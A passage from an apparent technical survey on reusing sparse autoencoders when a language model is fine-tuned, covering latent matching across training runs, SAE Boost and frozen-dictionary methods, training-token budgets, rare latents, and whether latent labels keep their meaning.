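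Paulo and Belrose paired the latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.2 to B2, while A2 has 0.85 to B1 and 0.8 to B2. Both are most similar to B1, but only one can be paired with it. The algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because those similarities add up to 1.7, compared with 1.05 for the alternative.

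They did this once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%, which would leave about 92,000 latents with no counterpart to copy a label from. A new autoencoder for a fine-tuned model would probably share even fewer, since the model and usually the text change as well.

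Latents with no match in another training run are often interpretable, so retraining could lose good ones. In one pair of runs, for example, a latent in the first run fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the latent paired with it in the second fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in no other run. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, but larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced it. ReLU autoencoders overlapped more than TopK ones.

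Newer results make the problem look less severe. In 96 runs on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, though their test was more lenient because it compared only decoder directions, and their dictionaries were half the size. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and many responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did much less damage to reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing the stable ones.

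Together, the unstable latents covered a similar part of the activation space in each run, so they were not just noise. To see how this can happen, suppose one run learns the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another learns $(2,-1,2)/3$, $(2,2,-1)/3$ and $(-1,2,2)/3$. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none of the latents match.

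Matching could therefore recover many of the labels for an owner who mostly uses common, influential latents. It is less reassuring for safety work, where the latent of interest may rarely fire and have little effect on average.

Differences between seeds also weaken the argument about local minima. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes these differences to the loss function having several regions of equally good solutions, with different seeds leading to different regions. If so, there is no particular reason to expect a random start to find the best dictionary, and the old weights may lead to one that is just as good and keeps more of the labels. The paper's method reduces the differences between seeds by forcing the inner product of each latent's encoder row and decoder direction to equal 1, but it doesn't give matching latents the same index.

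The lack of common numbering becomes a bigger problem when comparing many versions of a model. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M from different points in its pretraining. They fitted a separate autoencoder to each snapshot and a single crosscoder to all of them. The separate autoencoders reconstructed individual snapshots about as well as the crosscoder did, but had no shared numbering for following a latent over time. They also used 11% to 14% of their latents at once, compared with 1.9% to 3.5% for the crosscoder.

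These dictionaries described the weights that turn the model's final activations into word predictions, not the activations. Autoencoders trained separately on activations should also number their features differently. He and colleagues did not try starting each autoencoder from the previous one's weights, which would have kept the numbering consistent.

An owner who does train from scratch might be able to keep more of the old dictionary by reusing the old autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope had the same seed, and they think this helped other researchers match latents between neighbouring layers. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the apparent stability of another type of autoencoder to shared starting weights. Neither team tested shared starting weights on a model before and after fine-tuning, but the seed is easy to save.

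## Keeping the old latents fixed and adding new ones

Researchers can also freeze the old autoencoder and train a small set of new latents beside it. Each old latent keeps its index, encoder row and decoder direction, so a monitor built on it still computes the same function of the activation, and only the new latents need labels.

Continued training doesn't keep the old latents fixed, and it may not produce new ones either. In *Domain specific SAEs*, Jacob Drori continued training a general autoencoder for Gemma 2B on textbooks from one subject at a time. Reconstruction improved, but the encoder rows hardly changed and each latent still fired most strongly on the same texts, so the training revealed no new concepts from the subject. Drori concluded that all the latents had become very slightly more about that subject.

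Drori also trained a small autoencoder on the errors of the general one. It recovered slightly less of the model's lost predictive accuracy than continued training, but its latents fired more rarely on web text and were less similar to the old latents. In a blind comparison, two raters judged these latents more specific to mathematics than latents from a small autoencoder trained directly on the textbooks.

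### A second autoencoder for the error

In July 2025, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* and called it SAE Boost. It has three steps:

1. Run the frozen autoencoder on activations from the new text and compute its error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
2. Train a second, smaller autoencoder to predict this error from the activation.
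3. Add the two outputs, so that the full reconstruction is $\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \hat{\mathbf{e}}$.

The second autoencoder and its loss are

$$\hat{\mathbf{e}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S$$

where $S$ is the usual sparsity penalty. There is no decoder bias, so the second autoencoder outputs exactly zero when none of its latents fires, and the old reconstruction stays as it was.

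For example, suppose the old dictionary has one latent, with direction $(1, 0)$, and chemistry text contains a concept with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. At strength 5, the concept gives the activation $(3, 4)$. The old latent fires at 3 and reconstructs $(3, 0)$, which leaves an error of $(0, 4)$. The second autoencoder learns a latent with direction $(0, 1)$, which fires at 4, so the two reconstructions add up to $(3, 4)$. If the new latent has a threshold of 1, it stays off for an ordinary activation such as $(3, 0.5)$.

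However, the new latent's direction covers only 64% of the concept's squared length. The rest stays with an old latent whose label concerns something else, so steering the model with the new latent alone adds only part of the concept.

Koriagin and colleagues found that SAE Boost's latents resemble the old ones less than the latents from other methods do, and they take this as a sign that the latents capture new information. But some of the difference results from training on the error. In the example, the concept has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the old latent, but the learned direction has a similarity of 0.

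Both encoders take the same activation as input, so the pair works as a single autoencoder with a longer list of latents. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) proves the general result that adding the outputs of several autoencoders is equivalent to joining their dictionaries. The paper's boosting method makes repeated corrections, with each autoencoder taking as input the error left by the ones before it, while SAE Boost makes one correction per domain.

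### Results on chemistry, Russian and UN debates

Koriagin and colleagues used the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a general autoencoder for Qwen on educational web pages and used a public one for Llama. Each second autoencoder had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and trained on a billion tokens from one domain. The table gives results on text from that domain, before and after adding the second autoencoder. Variance explained is 1 − FVU.

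| Text | Model | Variance explained | Loss | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 0.571 → 0.716 | 0.94 → 0.77 | 47 → 52 |
| Chemistry | Llama | 0.551 → 0.702 | 1.21 → 1.00 | 52 → 57 |
| Russian | Qwen | 0.455 → 0.725 | 4.72 → 2.06 | 57 → 62 |
| Russian | Llama | 0.657 → 0.713 | 2.54 → 2.41 | 54 → 59 |
| UN debates | Qwen | 0.693 → 0.774 | 2.46 → 2.28 | 56 → 61 |
| UN debates | Llama | 0.668 → 0.756 | 2.35 → 2.24 | 55 → 60 |

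The loss figures seem to be the language model's total loss with the reconstruction in place, not the increase in loss. The gain was largest for Russian on Qwen, where the old autoencoder explained less than half of the variance. On general web text, the new latents changed variance explained and loss by less than 1%.

The next table compares SAE Boost with other ways of adapting the Qwen autoencoder to UN debates. Every method trained on a billion tokens.

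| Method | Variance explained, general text | L0, general text | Variance explained, UN debates | L0, UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old autoencoder, unchanged | 0.719 | 50 | 0.695 | 56 |
| SAE Boost | 0.719 | 50 | 0.774 | 61 |
| Extended dictionary, random start | 0.716 | 52 | 0.774 | 64 |
| Extended dictionary, copied start | 0.714 | 52 | 0.770 | 64 |
| Stitching | 0.719 | 50 | 0.703 | 57 |
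| Full continued training | 0.515 | 81 | 0.850 | 50 |

An extended dictionary adds 1,024 latents to the old autoencoder and trains only those. They start either from random weights or as copies of the old latents that are most active on the new text. This method is similar to SAE Boost because, with the old latents frozen, the error of the combined reconstruction, $\mathbf{x} - (\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \hat{\mathbf{e}})$, equals $\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}$. The main difference is probably that new and old latents in an extended dictionary share one limit on how many can be active, whereas SAE Boost gives the new ones a separate limit.

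The results are close too. On chemistry and Russian, the extended dictionary explained slightly more variance than SAE Boost (0.726 against 0.716, and 0.741 against 0.725) but used more latents. When Koriagin and colleagues allowed SAE Boost ten new latents per token instead of five, it reached 0.781 on UN debates with an L0 of 66. SAE Boost's small advantage at equal sparsity could be within the variation between training runs.

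The advantage grows when an owner adds several domains at once. With the additions for all three domains active, L0 on Russian text was 66 for SAE Boost and 81 for the extended dictionary, at nearly the same variance explained. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues write that they had hoped to train one autoencoder for every purpose but came to think this much less likely. Separate additions suit that situation, and the owner can remove one without affecting the others.

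Stitching did worst on the new text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) introduced stitching in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to compare autoencoders of different sizes. They moved latents from a large autoencoder into a small one and checked whether each added new information or only a finer version of what was already there. Koriagin and colleagues instead continued training the whole autoencoder, picked the 1,024 latents whose directions had changed most, and put them into the old dictionary. This recovered only 5% to 13% of the improvement from full continued training, depending on the domain.

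Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the moved latents were still tied to the general concepts they started from. Drori's textbook experiment suggests another explanation, that the improvement from continued training comes from small changes in many latents. If so, stage-wise model diffing has a similar limit, because the latents that rotated most may account for only a small part of what changed.

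### Forgetting, and mixing in old data

Full continued training fitted the new text best by a wide margin, explaining 85% of the variance on UN debates with 50 active latents. SAE Boost explained 79.8% even with more active latents (an L0 of 106), after its sparsity setting was raised from five to 50. Continued training can repurpose the whole old dictionary, whereas SAE Boost has only its 1,024 new latents.

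However, the autoencoder became much worse at reconstructing general text, where unexplained variance rose from 28% to 49% after training on UN debates, 48% after Russian and 55% after chemistry. L0 also rose, so the old latents had not simply stopped firing. A latent that never fires on the new text gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. The damage therefore probably comes from latents that fire on both kinds of text and change direction to fit the new text, and from changes to the shared decoder bias.

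The usual remedy is to mix some of the old data into the training text. Suppose one latent has to represent two equally strong concepts, an old one and a new one, whose directions are 60 degrees apart. Training on the new concept alone turns the latent fully toward it, so the latent misses 75% of the old concept's squared length. If a fifth of the examples contain the old concept, the best direction misses 64% of the old concept and 1.5% of the new one. With equal shares, it misses 25% of each. Mixing therefore reduces the error on the old concept but increases it on the new one, whereas a second latent would remove both errors. A real dictionary has some spare latents, so its trade-off should be milder.

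Koriagin and colleagues tried continued training with different numbers of steps and different mixtures of general text and UN debates. They plotted variance explained on one kind of text against the other, and SAE Boost came closer than these versions to the ideal corner, where both are high. Mixing did not remove the trade-off in their tests, but they did not quantify the remaining forgetting. Closeness to the corner counts both kinds of text equally, so someone who will mostly study UN debates might prefer a mixture that does slightly worse on general text. A practical advantage of SAE Boost is that it needs no general text.

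Even when the old latents are frozen, the combined reconstruction can get worse, because poorly trained new latents can fire where they should not. Adding a second autoencoder trained on fewer than 100 million tokens lowered the variance explained on general text by up to 31%.

### When the language model has changed too

In all these experiments the language model stayed the same and only the text changed. The old autoencoder was as accurate as before on general text, so its extra error on chemistry came mostly from concepts that were rare or absent in its training data. Fine-tuning a language model also shifts concepts already in the old dictionary, which adds to the error.

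In the earlier toy case, where a JumpReLU latent falls just below its threshold, the reconstruction error includes the latent's whole activation. A second autoencoder trained on that error would learn a near-copy of the old latent, with a new number and no label, which would look like something fine-tuning had added to the model. If fine-tuning the model rotates the directions of 50 active latents by ten degrees each, continued training can rotate the decoder directions to match, but SAE Boost has about five new latents per token to correct all 50.

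In the Mistral test by Kissane and colleagues, outlier activations caused most of the base autoencoder's error. They could also dominate the second autoencoder's training unless the owner filters them out. On Gemma v1 2B, transfer failed altogether, so the second autoencoder would have no working reconstruction to add to.

Freezing the old weights protects them in any model. The warning about narrow text probably applies to chat models too, because conversations also leave many web-text latents unused. But the amount of forgetting may differ, because Koriagin and colleagues trained on a billion tokens from a single domain, 200 times as many as Kissane and colleagues used on varied web text. Adding a few new latents should give a good fit only where the old autoencoder already transfers well, as on Gemma 2. Elsewhere, an owner could first recalibrate the old latents with a short run on varied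 text, then freeze them and add new ones for conversations.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoid the mixed error by freezing part of the base model itself in place of an old autoencoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. At each layer they keep the base model's MLP and train a transcoder $T$ so that

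$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(\mathbf{x}) + T(\mathbf{x}) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\mathbf{x})$$

A transcoder added to the base model's MLP has to learn only what fine-tuning changed. One study compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned to reason at length. Replacing the fine-tuned model's MLPs with the base model's changed its top choice of next token 28.5% of the time. Adding transcoders with an average of 0.1 to 10 active latents per layer cut this to between 13.6% and 9.2%. Such small numbers of active latents suggest that the change from fine-tuning is much simpler to describe than the whole activation.

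Only about 9% of the new latents related directly to reasoning behaviour, such as writing "wait". Most fired on general language or technical content. A latent's example texts show where the computation changed but not whether the concept is new, so the base model may already have had those concepts. The method also misses changes to attention, and all its latents have to be labelled.

### Freezing only the encoder, or changing the language model

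Partial freezing lies between continued training and adding latents. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, freeze an autoencoder's encoder and retrain only its decoder. Their autoencoders take as input the difference between an image generator's activations for a safe prompt and for a matching harmful one. After training on six categories of harm, they adapt the decoder to a seventh, sexual content, using at most a few hundred examples. By default, a fifth of the training samples during this adaptation come from the old categories, to limit forgetting.

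With the encoder fixed, each latent fires on exactly the same inputs and at the same strength as before, and only its contribution to the reconstruction changes. Training also becomes easier. Leaving aside any extra penalties, finding the decoder is a least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}},\,\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}} \sum_i \|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}_i - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2$$

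A few hundred examples cannot determine thousands of directions, so the old decoder weights and the replayed data still matter. Decoder training also cannot repair a latent that has fallen below its threshold, as in the toy case, because a latent that never fires contributes nothing, regardless of its direction.

The results depended on the autoencoder's position in the image generator, FLUX.1 Dev. In the middle blocks, decoder training cut the share of harmful images on sexual prompts from 16.2% to 11.8%, compared with 16.5% for the generator without steering. In the later blocks, decoder training slightly lowered the share on these prompts but raised it across all categories from 21.8% to 24.4%. Xue and colleagues measured harmful images, not how well the latents kept their meaning, so this is weak evidence for language models.

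*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a more selective version. Between training cycles, it keeps only the encoder rows of the latents that matter most for the next-token loss and reinitializes everything else, including the whole decoder.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) also freezes the autoencoder, but trains low-rank adapters in the language model so that it works better with the autoencoder's reconstructions. With 15 million tokens of training, this closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss that the reconstructions cause. But it changes the model that the owner wants to study and adds no latents to the dictionary. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) got slightly better results without changing the language model, by briefly training the autoencoder on the model's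 predictions as well as its activations.

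## How many training tokens are needed

Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens to train about a thousand new latents. The Mistral run of July 2024 updated a whole dictionary with 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for the autoencoder trained from scratch. That comparison is the main reason continued training appears to need so few tokens, but it comes from one model and measures only average performance on web text.

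### Tokens and updates

Five million tokens is 0.625% of 800 million. The two runs had different batch sizes, though, so the numbers of weight updates are much closer:

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{256} \approx 19{,}500, \qquad \frac{800{,}000{,}000}{4{,}096} \approx 195{,}000$$

The short run made 10% as many updates as the long one.

Most of the computation scales with the number of tokens. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) divides it into running the language model to produce activations and training the autoencoder on them. A common estimate is that each token takes two operations per weight to run a network and six to train it. By that estimate, each token in the Mistral experiment needed about 7 billion operations in the lower half of the language model and 6.4 billion in the autoencoder. Total computation for both parts falls to 0.625% in the short run. Work done once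 per update, mainly reading and rewriting about a billion autoencoder weights, falls only to 10%. Small batches also use a graphics processor less efficiently, so the short run was probably less than 160 times faster.

Someone with autoencoders at many layers can collect activations for all of them in one pass through the language model. Training the autoencoders then takes most of the compute, nearly nine-tenths for a full set on Pythia-1B, as calculated from the totals that Ghilardi and colleagues give.

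The number of updates also limits how far the weights can move. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update if successive gradients agree. McDougall and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00007 for Gemma Scope 2. On Mistral, a decoder direction of length 1 has 4,096 coordinates, with a typical size of about 0.016. Around 220 consistent updates at that learning rate could replace the direction completely, so 19,500 updates are plenty for a latent that fires in every batch.

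The 800 million tokens were a chosen budget, and nobody showed that training from scratch needs that many. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), complete training runs used 5 to 50 million activations, with one to three passes over them, and larger dictionaries took longer to converge. Lieberum and colleagues trained their autoencoders for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on 4 or 8 billion tokens. Five million tokens is as many as some complete runs used in 2023, but less than a thousandth of the 8 billion used for Gemma. Measuring how much training the old weights saved on Mistral would require finding how few tokens a randomly initialized autoencoder needs to reach the same quality.

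Google has not published a token count for Gemma Scope 2's continued training, so we can't tell from it how many tokens are needed. Gemma Scope 2's sparsity warmup runs for 50,000 steps with batches of 4,096 tokens, which takes 205 million tokens. If the chat autoencoders also went through this warmup, they were trained on at least 40 times as many tokens as the Mistral autoencoder.

### Rare latents get few examples

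An average such as FVU can recover long before every latent has adapted to the new model. No experiment has measured this for individual latents, but the table shows how large the difference could be by giving the expected number of times a latent fires during training.

| Latent fires once in | 5 million tokens | 15 million tokens | 800 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 5,000 | 15,000 | 800,000 |
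| 100,000 tokens | 50 | 150 | 8,000 |
| 10 million tokens | 0.5 | 1.5 | 80 |

If most of a dictionary's latents fire rarely, they could all be out of date without much effect on average FVU or loss added. The Mistral autoencoders have about 131,000 latents, of which roughly 100 are active on a token. If 100,000 of the latents each fired once in 100,000 tokens, together they would supply an average of only one of the 100 active latents per token.

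Fifty examples are few for learning a direction. Suppose a concept accounts for 1% of an activation's squared length where it appears, and the other latents leave 35% unexplained. The unexplained part is then 35 times the size of the concept. Averaging over $n$ examples divides it by $n$, if it varies randomly from one example to the next, so the estimated direction has a cosine similarity with the true one of

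$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 35/n}}$$

A latent's direction estimated from 50 new examples has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the correct direction, and 8,000 examples raise this to 0.998. An old direction that is now wrong by 20 degrees still has a similarity of 0.94, so it is more accurate than an estimate from 50 new examples alone. The new estimate matches it after about 260 examples, or 26 million tokens for a latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens.

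The size of the updates is less of an obstacle. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of that weight's recent gradients. A latent that fires in one batch out of 390 has a small average, so with the usual settings each of its updates is about 18 times as large as those of a latent that fires in every batch. Fifty such updates could turn the latent's direction a long way, possibly away from the correct one.

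Rare latents can still work after a short run. If fine-tuning the model did not change how it represents a concept, the old latent needs no new examples. Corrections that many latents share, such as a change in the decoder bias, can be learned from common tokens. Having too few examples matters most for a rare concept whose representation has changed in its own way, and for a new concept that has no latent yet. Koriagin and colleagues found that new latents trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could make reconstruction of general text much worse.

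Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead only if it never activated over 10 million tokens, so a 5-million-token run is also too short to count dead latents by their standard.

### Following a model through pretraining

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied how concepts form while a language model learns, using saved copies (checkpoints) of Pythia and GPT-2 models. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an autoencoder from random weights on the first checkpoint, then starts each later autoencoder from the one before it.

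In one example on Pythia-410M, the first autoencoder was trained on 300 million tokens. The next four used 5 million each, and the rest used 15 million each, a twentieth of the first amount. Across all 57 checkpoints, the total was about 1.1 billion tokens. Training every autoencoder on 300 million would have taken about 17 billion.

Xu and colleagues also trained an autoencoder from scratch on the final checkpoint. The autoencoder from the series reached similar loss, explained variance and L0, and converged much faster. This supports the Mistral result with a different model and many more updates of the dictionary. However, the autoencoder from the series had already been trained on every earlier checkpoint, so the last 15 million tokens were only a small part of its training data.

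The 5-million-token runs were also unusually easy. They cover the language model's first eight training steps, when its weights had hardly moved from their random starting values. Later in the schedule, where neighbouring checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, the autoencoder was trained on three times as many tokens. All the text also came from the same collection, whereas moving an autoencoder from a base model to a chat model usually involves a change of text as well.

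The argument for short runs rests on a limit to how much activations can change in one step of training the language model. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ the largest gradient and $L$ the sensitivity of the activation to the weights, then

$$\|\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{x}_{t-1}\|_2 \le \eta L G$$

After $T$ steps, the activation has moved by at most $T\eta LG$. Brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate therefore keeps the activations close to where the old autoencoder fits, but long fine-tuning can move them far away. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and an approximation that holds for small steps, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not meet these assumptions. The bound also doesn't determine how many tokens are needed, because a small movement in a rare concept may need more data than a large movement shared by all concepts.

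SAE-Track provides no evidence on rare latents because Xu and colleagues excluded dead latents and those with extremely low activation from their analysis. This makes sense for a study of how typical concepts form, but the excluded latents are the most likely to need longer training.

### Moving an autoencoder between layers

Neighbouring layers of a model resemble each other much as a base model and its fine-tuned version do. In 2024, Ghilardi and colleagues found that autoencoder weights also transfer between layers, to both later and earlier ones. Reconstruction gets worse as the distance between layers grows, and the decline correlates with the average angle between their activations.

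*Group-SAE* uses this angle to decide which layers can share an autoencoder. Each shared autoencoder still trains on a billion tokens, but each token's activation comes from one randomly chosen layer in the group. With six groups on Pythia-1B, each layer therefore supplies less than half the usual number of activations. The shared autoencoders had an average FVU of 0.182, compared with 0.188 for smaller separate ones that took the same compute to train. The language model's loss rose by 6.4% with the shared autoencoders and by 8.1% with the smaller ones.

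The rule for sharing an autoencoder between layers limits the largest angle within a group to an average of 0.2, where 1 stands for 180 degrees. On this scale, the angle is about 0.09 between the base Mistral and its mathematics version, where transfer worked, and about 0.27 between the base Gemma and its code version, where transfer failed. This threshold may not apply to fine-tuned models, but an angle well below it would be a reason to try a short run first.

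These results are about sharing and reusing weights, so they don't give a token count for adapting an autoencoder to another layer. They suggest the count should rise with the angle.

### A test with known latents

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* uses synthetic data whose true concepts are known, so researchers can check whether continued training has found them. They can't check this on real activations, because nobody knows the true concepts. Each learned latent is matched as well as possible to a true one, and the recovery score is the average correlation between their strengths. The test data contain combinations of latents that never occurred in training.

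The trained TopK decoder reached 0.94 in 5 rounds, while the random dictionary took about 50, largely because the trained decoder began at 0.87 and the random dictionary at 0.30. The head start was smaller with ReLU and JumpReLU decoders but still saved 20 to 50 rounds.

The experiment used a classical dictionary-learning algorithm that has no encoder. Each round computes the latent strengths separately for each activation with the dictionary fixed, then improves the dictionary with the strengths fixed. Rounds therefore don't correspond to tokens or to updates in ordinary autoencoder training. The tenfold saving in rounds shows that the old directions were a good starting point, but it doesn't imply a tenfold saving for an autoencoder whose encoder also has to adapt.

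The small size of the dictionary tested is a bigger limitation. The paper's text gives its size as 100 latents, but the figure caption gives 5,000. The smaller number is more plausible, because the paper also reports that the advantage disappears at 5,000 latents or more, where neither starting point produces a good dictionary. Even the smallest Gemma Scope autoencoders have about 16,000 latents.

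More data did not reliably help the autoencoders either. In a separate test with 100 latents, as the number of training examples rose from 100 to 100,000, the recovery scores for TopK and ReLU levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45, and the score for JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. The classical algorithm's score rose from 0.5 to 0.98 with only 1,000 examples. Real activations may behave differently, but an owner shouldn't assume that training on ten times as many tokens will find the right directions if a short run has not.

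### Changing the objective instead of the model

In the short run that Karvonen tested, the language model stays the same and the autoencoder's loss changes. The new loss adds the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities shift when the reconstruction replaces the real activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\text{KL}}$$

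The factor $\alpha$, recalculated for each batch, keeps the two terms equal in size. Any sparsity penalty then keeps its relative weight, so the owner doesn't need to retune it.

Karvonen applied this loss to only the last 25 million of 500 million training tokens, which cut the added loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, this short run did as well as or better than applying the loss to all 500 million tokens when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active. With 20 active latents, the short run did worse and had not converged, so very sparse autoencoders may need longer runs.

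Another result helps explain why so few tokens were enough. Karvonen restricted the change to each weight matrix to rank 2, so it could use only two independent directions, and still got more than half of the improvement. Much of the error must therefore have been simple and common to many latents, and a short run can fix that kind of error from common tokens. The outlier activations on Mistral caused a similarly concentrated error. A new concept from fine-tuning might affect only one latent, so we can't infer much from these results about how long it would take to learn.

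The benefit also depended on the measure. For ReLU autoencoders, the short run improved scores for finding individual concepts and for separating related facts, such as a city's country and its language, but lowered scores for removing a misleading association from a classifier. The changes for TopK autoencoders were smaller and mixed. So 25 million tokens looked sufficient when judged by loss added, but were not sufficient on every measure.

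Each of these tokens requires two forward passes and one backward pass through the language model, about four times the computation of a single forward pass. Ordinary training requires only one forward pass, which can stop at the autoencoder's layer. For an autoencoder halfway up the model, 25 million of these tokens therefore require as much language-model computation as 200 million ordinary ones.

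### Estimating the number for a particular model

Someone who only wants good average reconstruction on familiar text can start with 5 to 15 million tokens if the old autoencoder already transfers reasonably well. No published evidence shows that a short run would be enough for a model like Gemma v1 2B, where transfer fails, and the old weights might save little training there.

Someone who needs particular latents can estimate the token count from the rarest one. If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens and should get $n$ examples, the run needs about $n/p$ tokens. With $n = 300$, a latent that fires once in 1,000 tokens needs 300,000 tokens, and one that fires once in 100,000 needs 30 million. The 300 is a rough guide based on the toy calculation above, and a concept that has moved very little needs fewer examples.

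Choosing the right text can reduce the number of tokens needed. Suppose a refusal latent fires once in 100,000 tokens of ordinary conversation but once in 1,000 tokens of conversations where users make harmful requests. If those conversations make up 5% of a 5-million-token run, the latent fires about 300 times instead of 50. The rest of the text should stay varied to protect the other latents.

The owner can also use the results to decide when to stop training. Batra and colleagues tracked FVU against training tokens for LLaVA-MORE, and the owner can do the same for any model by saving copies of the autoencoder at, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 million tokens. It helps to plot FVU separately for held-out tokens on which the latents of interest fire, since the overall curve will usually flatten first.

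## Whether latents keep their base-model meaning

A long enough run improves the fit, but the old labels may no longer apply. If they don't, continued training loses much of its advantage over a new autoencoder. Researchers often call latents "aligned" between an old and a new dictionary, and the word can refer to three different claims:

- Same index: latent 500 in the new autoencoder started as latent 500 in the old one.
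- Same direction: its decoder direction has hardly turned, so the cosine similarity between old and new is close to 1.
- Same meaning: it fires on the same things as before and has the same effect on the language model's output.

Only sameness of meaning justifies keeping a label.

### What continued training does and doesn't preserve

Continued training guarantees the same index, because it adjusts the weights without reordering the latents. It also tends to keep directions similar. For a single activation, the gradient of the squared error with respect to a latent's decoder direction is

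$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mathbf{d}_i}\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 = -2 f_i\,(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

A latent that already fits the new model gets little net gradient, because the reconstruction errors on its tokens point in different directions and mostly cancel. A latent that doesn't fire has $f_i = 0$ and gets no gradient. An unchanged direction may therefore mean only that the latent rarely fired during fine-tuning.

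Meaning has no such protection. A JumpReLU latent fires when

$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i > \theta_i$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its encoder row, $b_i$ its bias and $\theta_i$ its threshold. The decoder direction does not appear in this condition. Fine-tuning the language model changes $\mathbf{x}$, and continued training can change the other three, so a latent can fire on different text while its decoder direction stays the same.

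A latent's effect on the output also depends on the later layers, which fine-tuning changes. Batra and colleagues removed the direction for "facing" in PaliGemma 2, which raised accuracy by 3.3 points before instruction tuning and lowered it by 6.9 points afterwards. The small gain may be noise, but the direction clearly mattered more after tuning.

### How a label goes out of date

The most visible change is rotation. If a latent's direction turns by 60 degrees, only a quarter of its squared length lies along the old direction, so its label probably needs replacing. But a latent sometimes has to rotate to keep its meaning. If fine-tuning turns the language model's own direction for sarcasm by 30 degrees, the sarcasm latent has to turn with it, so a cosine of 0.87 between the latent's old and new directions would be a sign that it still represents sarcasm.

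Changes to the encoder are easier to miss. Suppose a latent has the decoder direction $(1, 0)$, the encoder row $(1, -0.5)$ and a threshold of 1. It fires at a strength of 2 on concept A, whose activation is $(2, 0)$, but stays off on concept B, whose activation $(1.5, 2)$ gives a value of only 0.5. If B becomes common after fine-tuning, training may change the encoder row to $(1, 0)$, because the latent can then reconstruct part of B. The latent now fires on both concepts, at strengths of 2 and 1.5. The cosine between its old and new decoder directions is still 1, but the cosine between its old and new encoder rows is 0.89.

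Lowering a latent's threshold can make its old label accurate again, but lowering it too far can make the label wrong. In the earlier toy example, the value of the latent with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ fell to 1.72, below its threshold of 1.8, so it stopped firing. Lowering the threshold to 1.7 restores the old behaviour. Lowering it to 1.0 also makes the latent fire on the activation $(1.6, 0.1)$, which mostly belongs to another latent.

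Finally, a dead latent can start firing again with a new meaning. Fine-tuning may push its value over the threshold, and further training can then change its direction to fit the new model's activations. Some training recipes also deliberately reset dead latents, so that only the index stays the same. Any label for such a latent was based on few texts, so the owner should keep a list of latents that were dead on the base model and relabel any that now fire.

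### Text tokens, image tokens and rotation

The kind of token used for continued training can greatly affect rotation. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (February 2026), Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues continued training the Llama Scope autoencoders, made for the base Llama-3.1-8B, on the activations of the multimodal model LLaVA-MORE. Each training example had 575 image tokens and a short question. They trained separate versions on text tokens, image tokens and full sequences, plus one on full sequences starting from random weights. FVU is averaged over layers, with the range in brackets.

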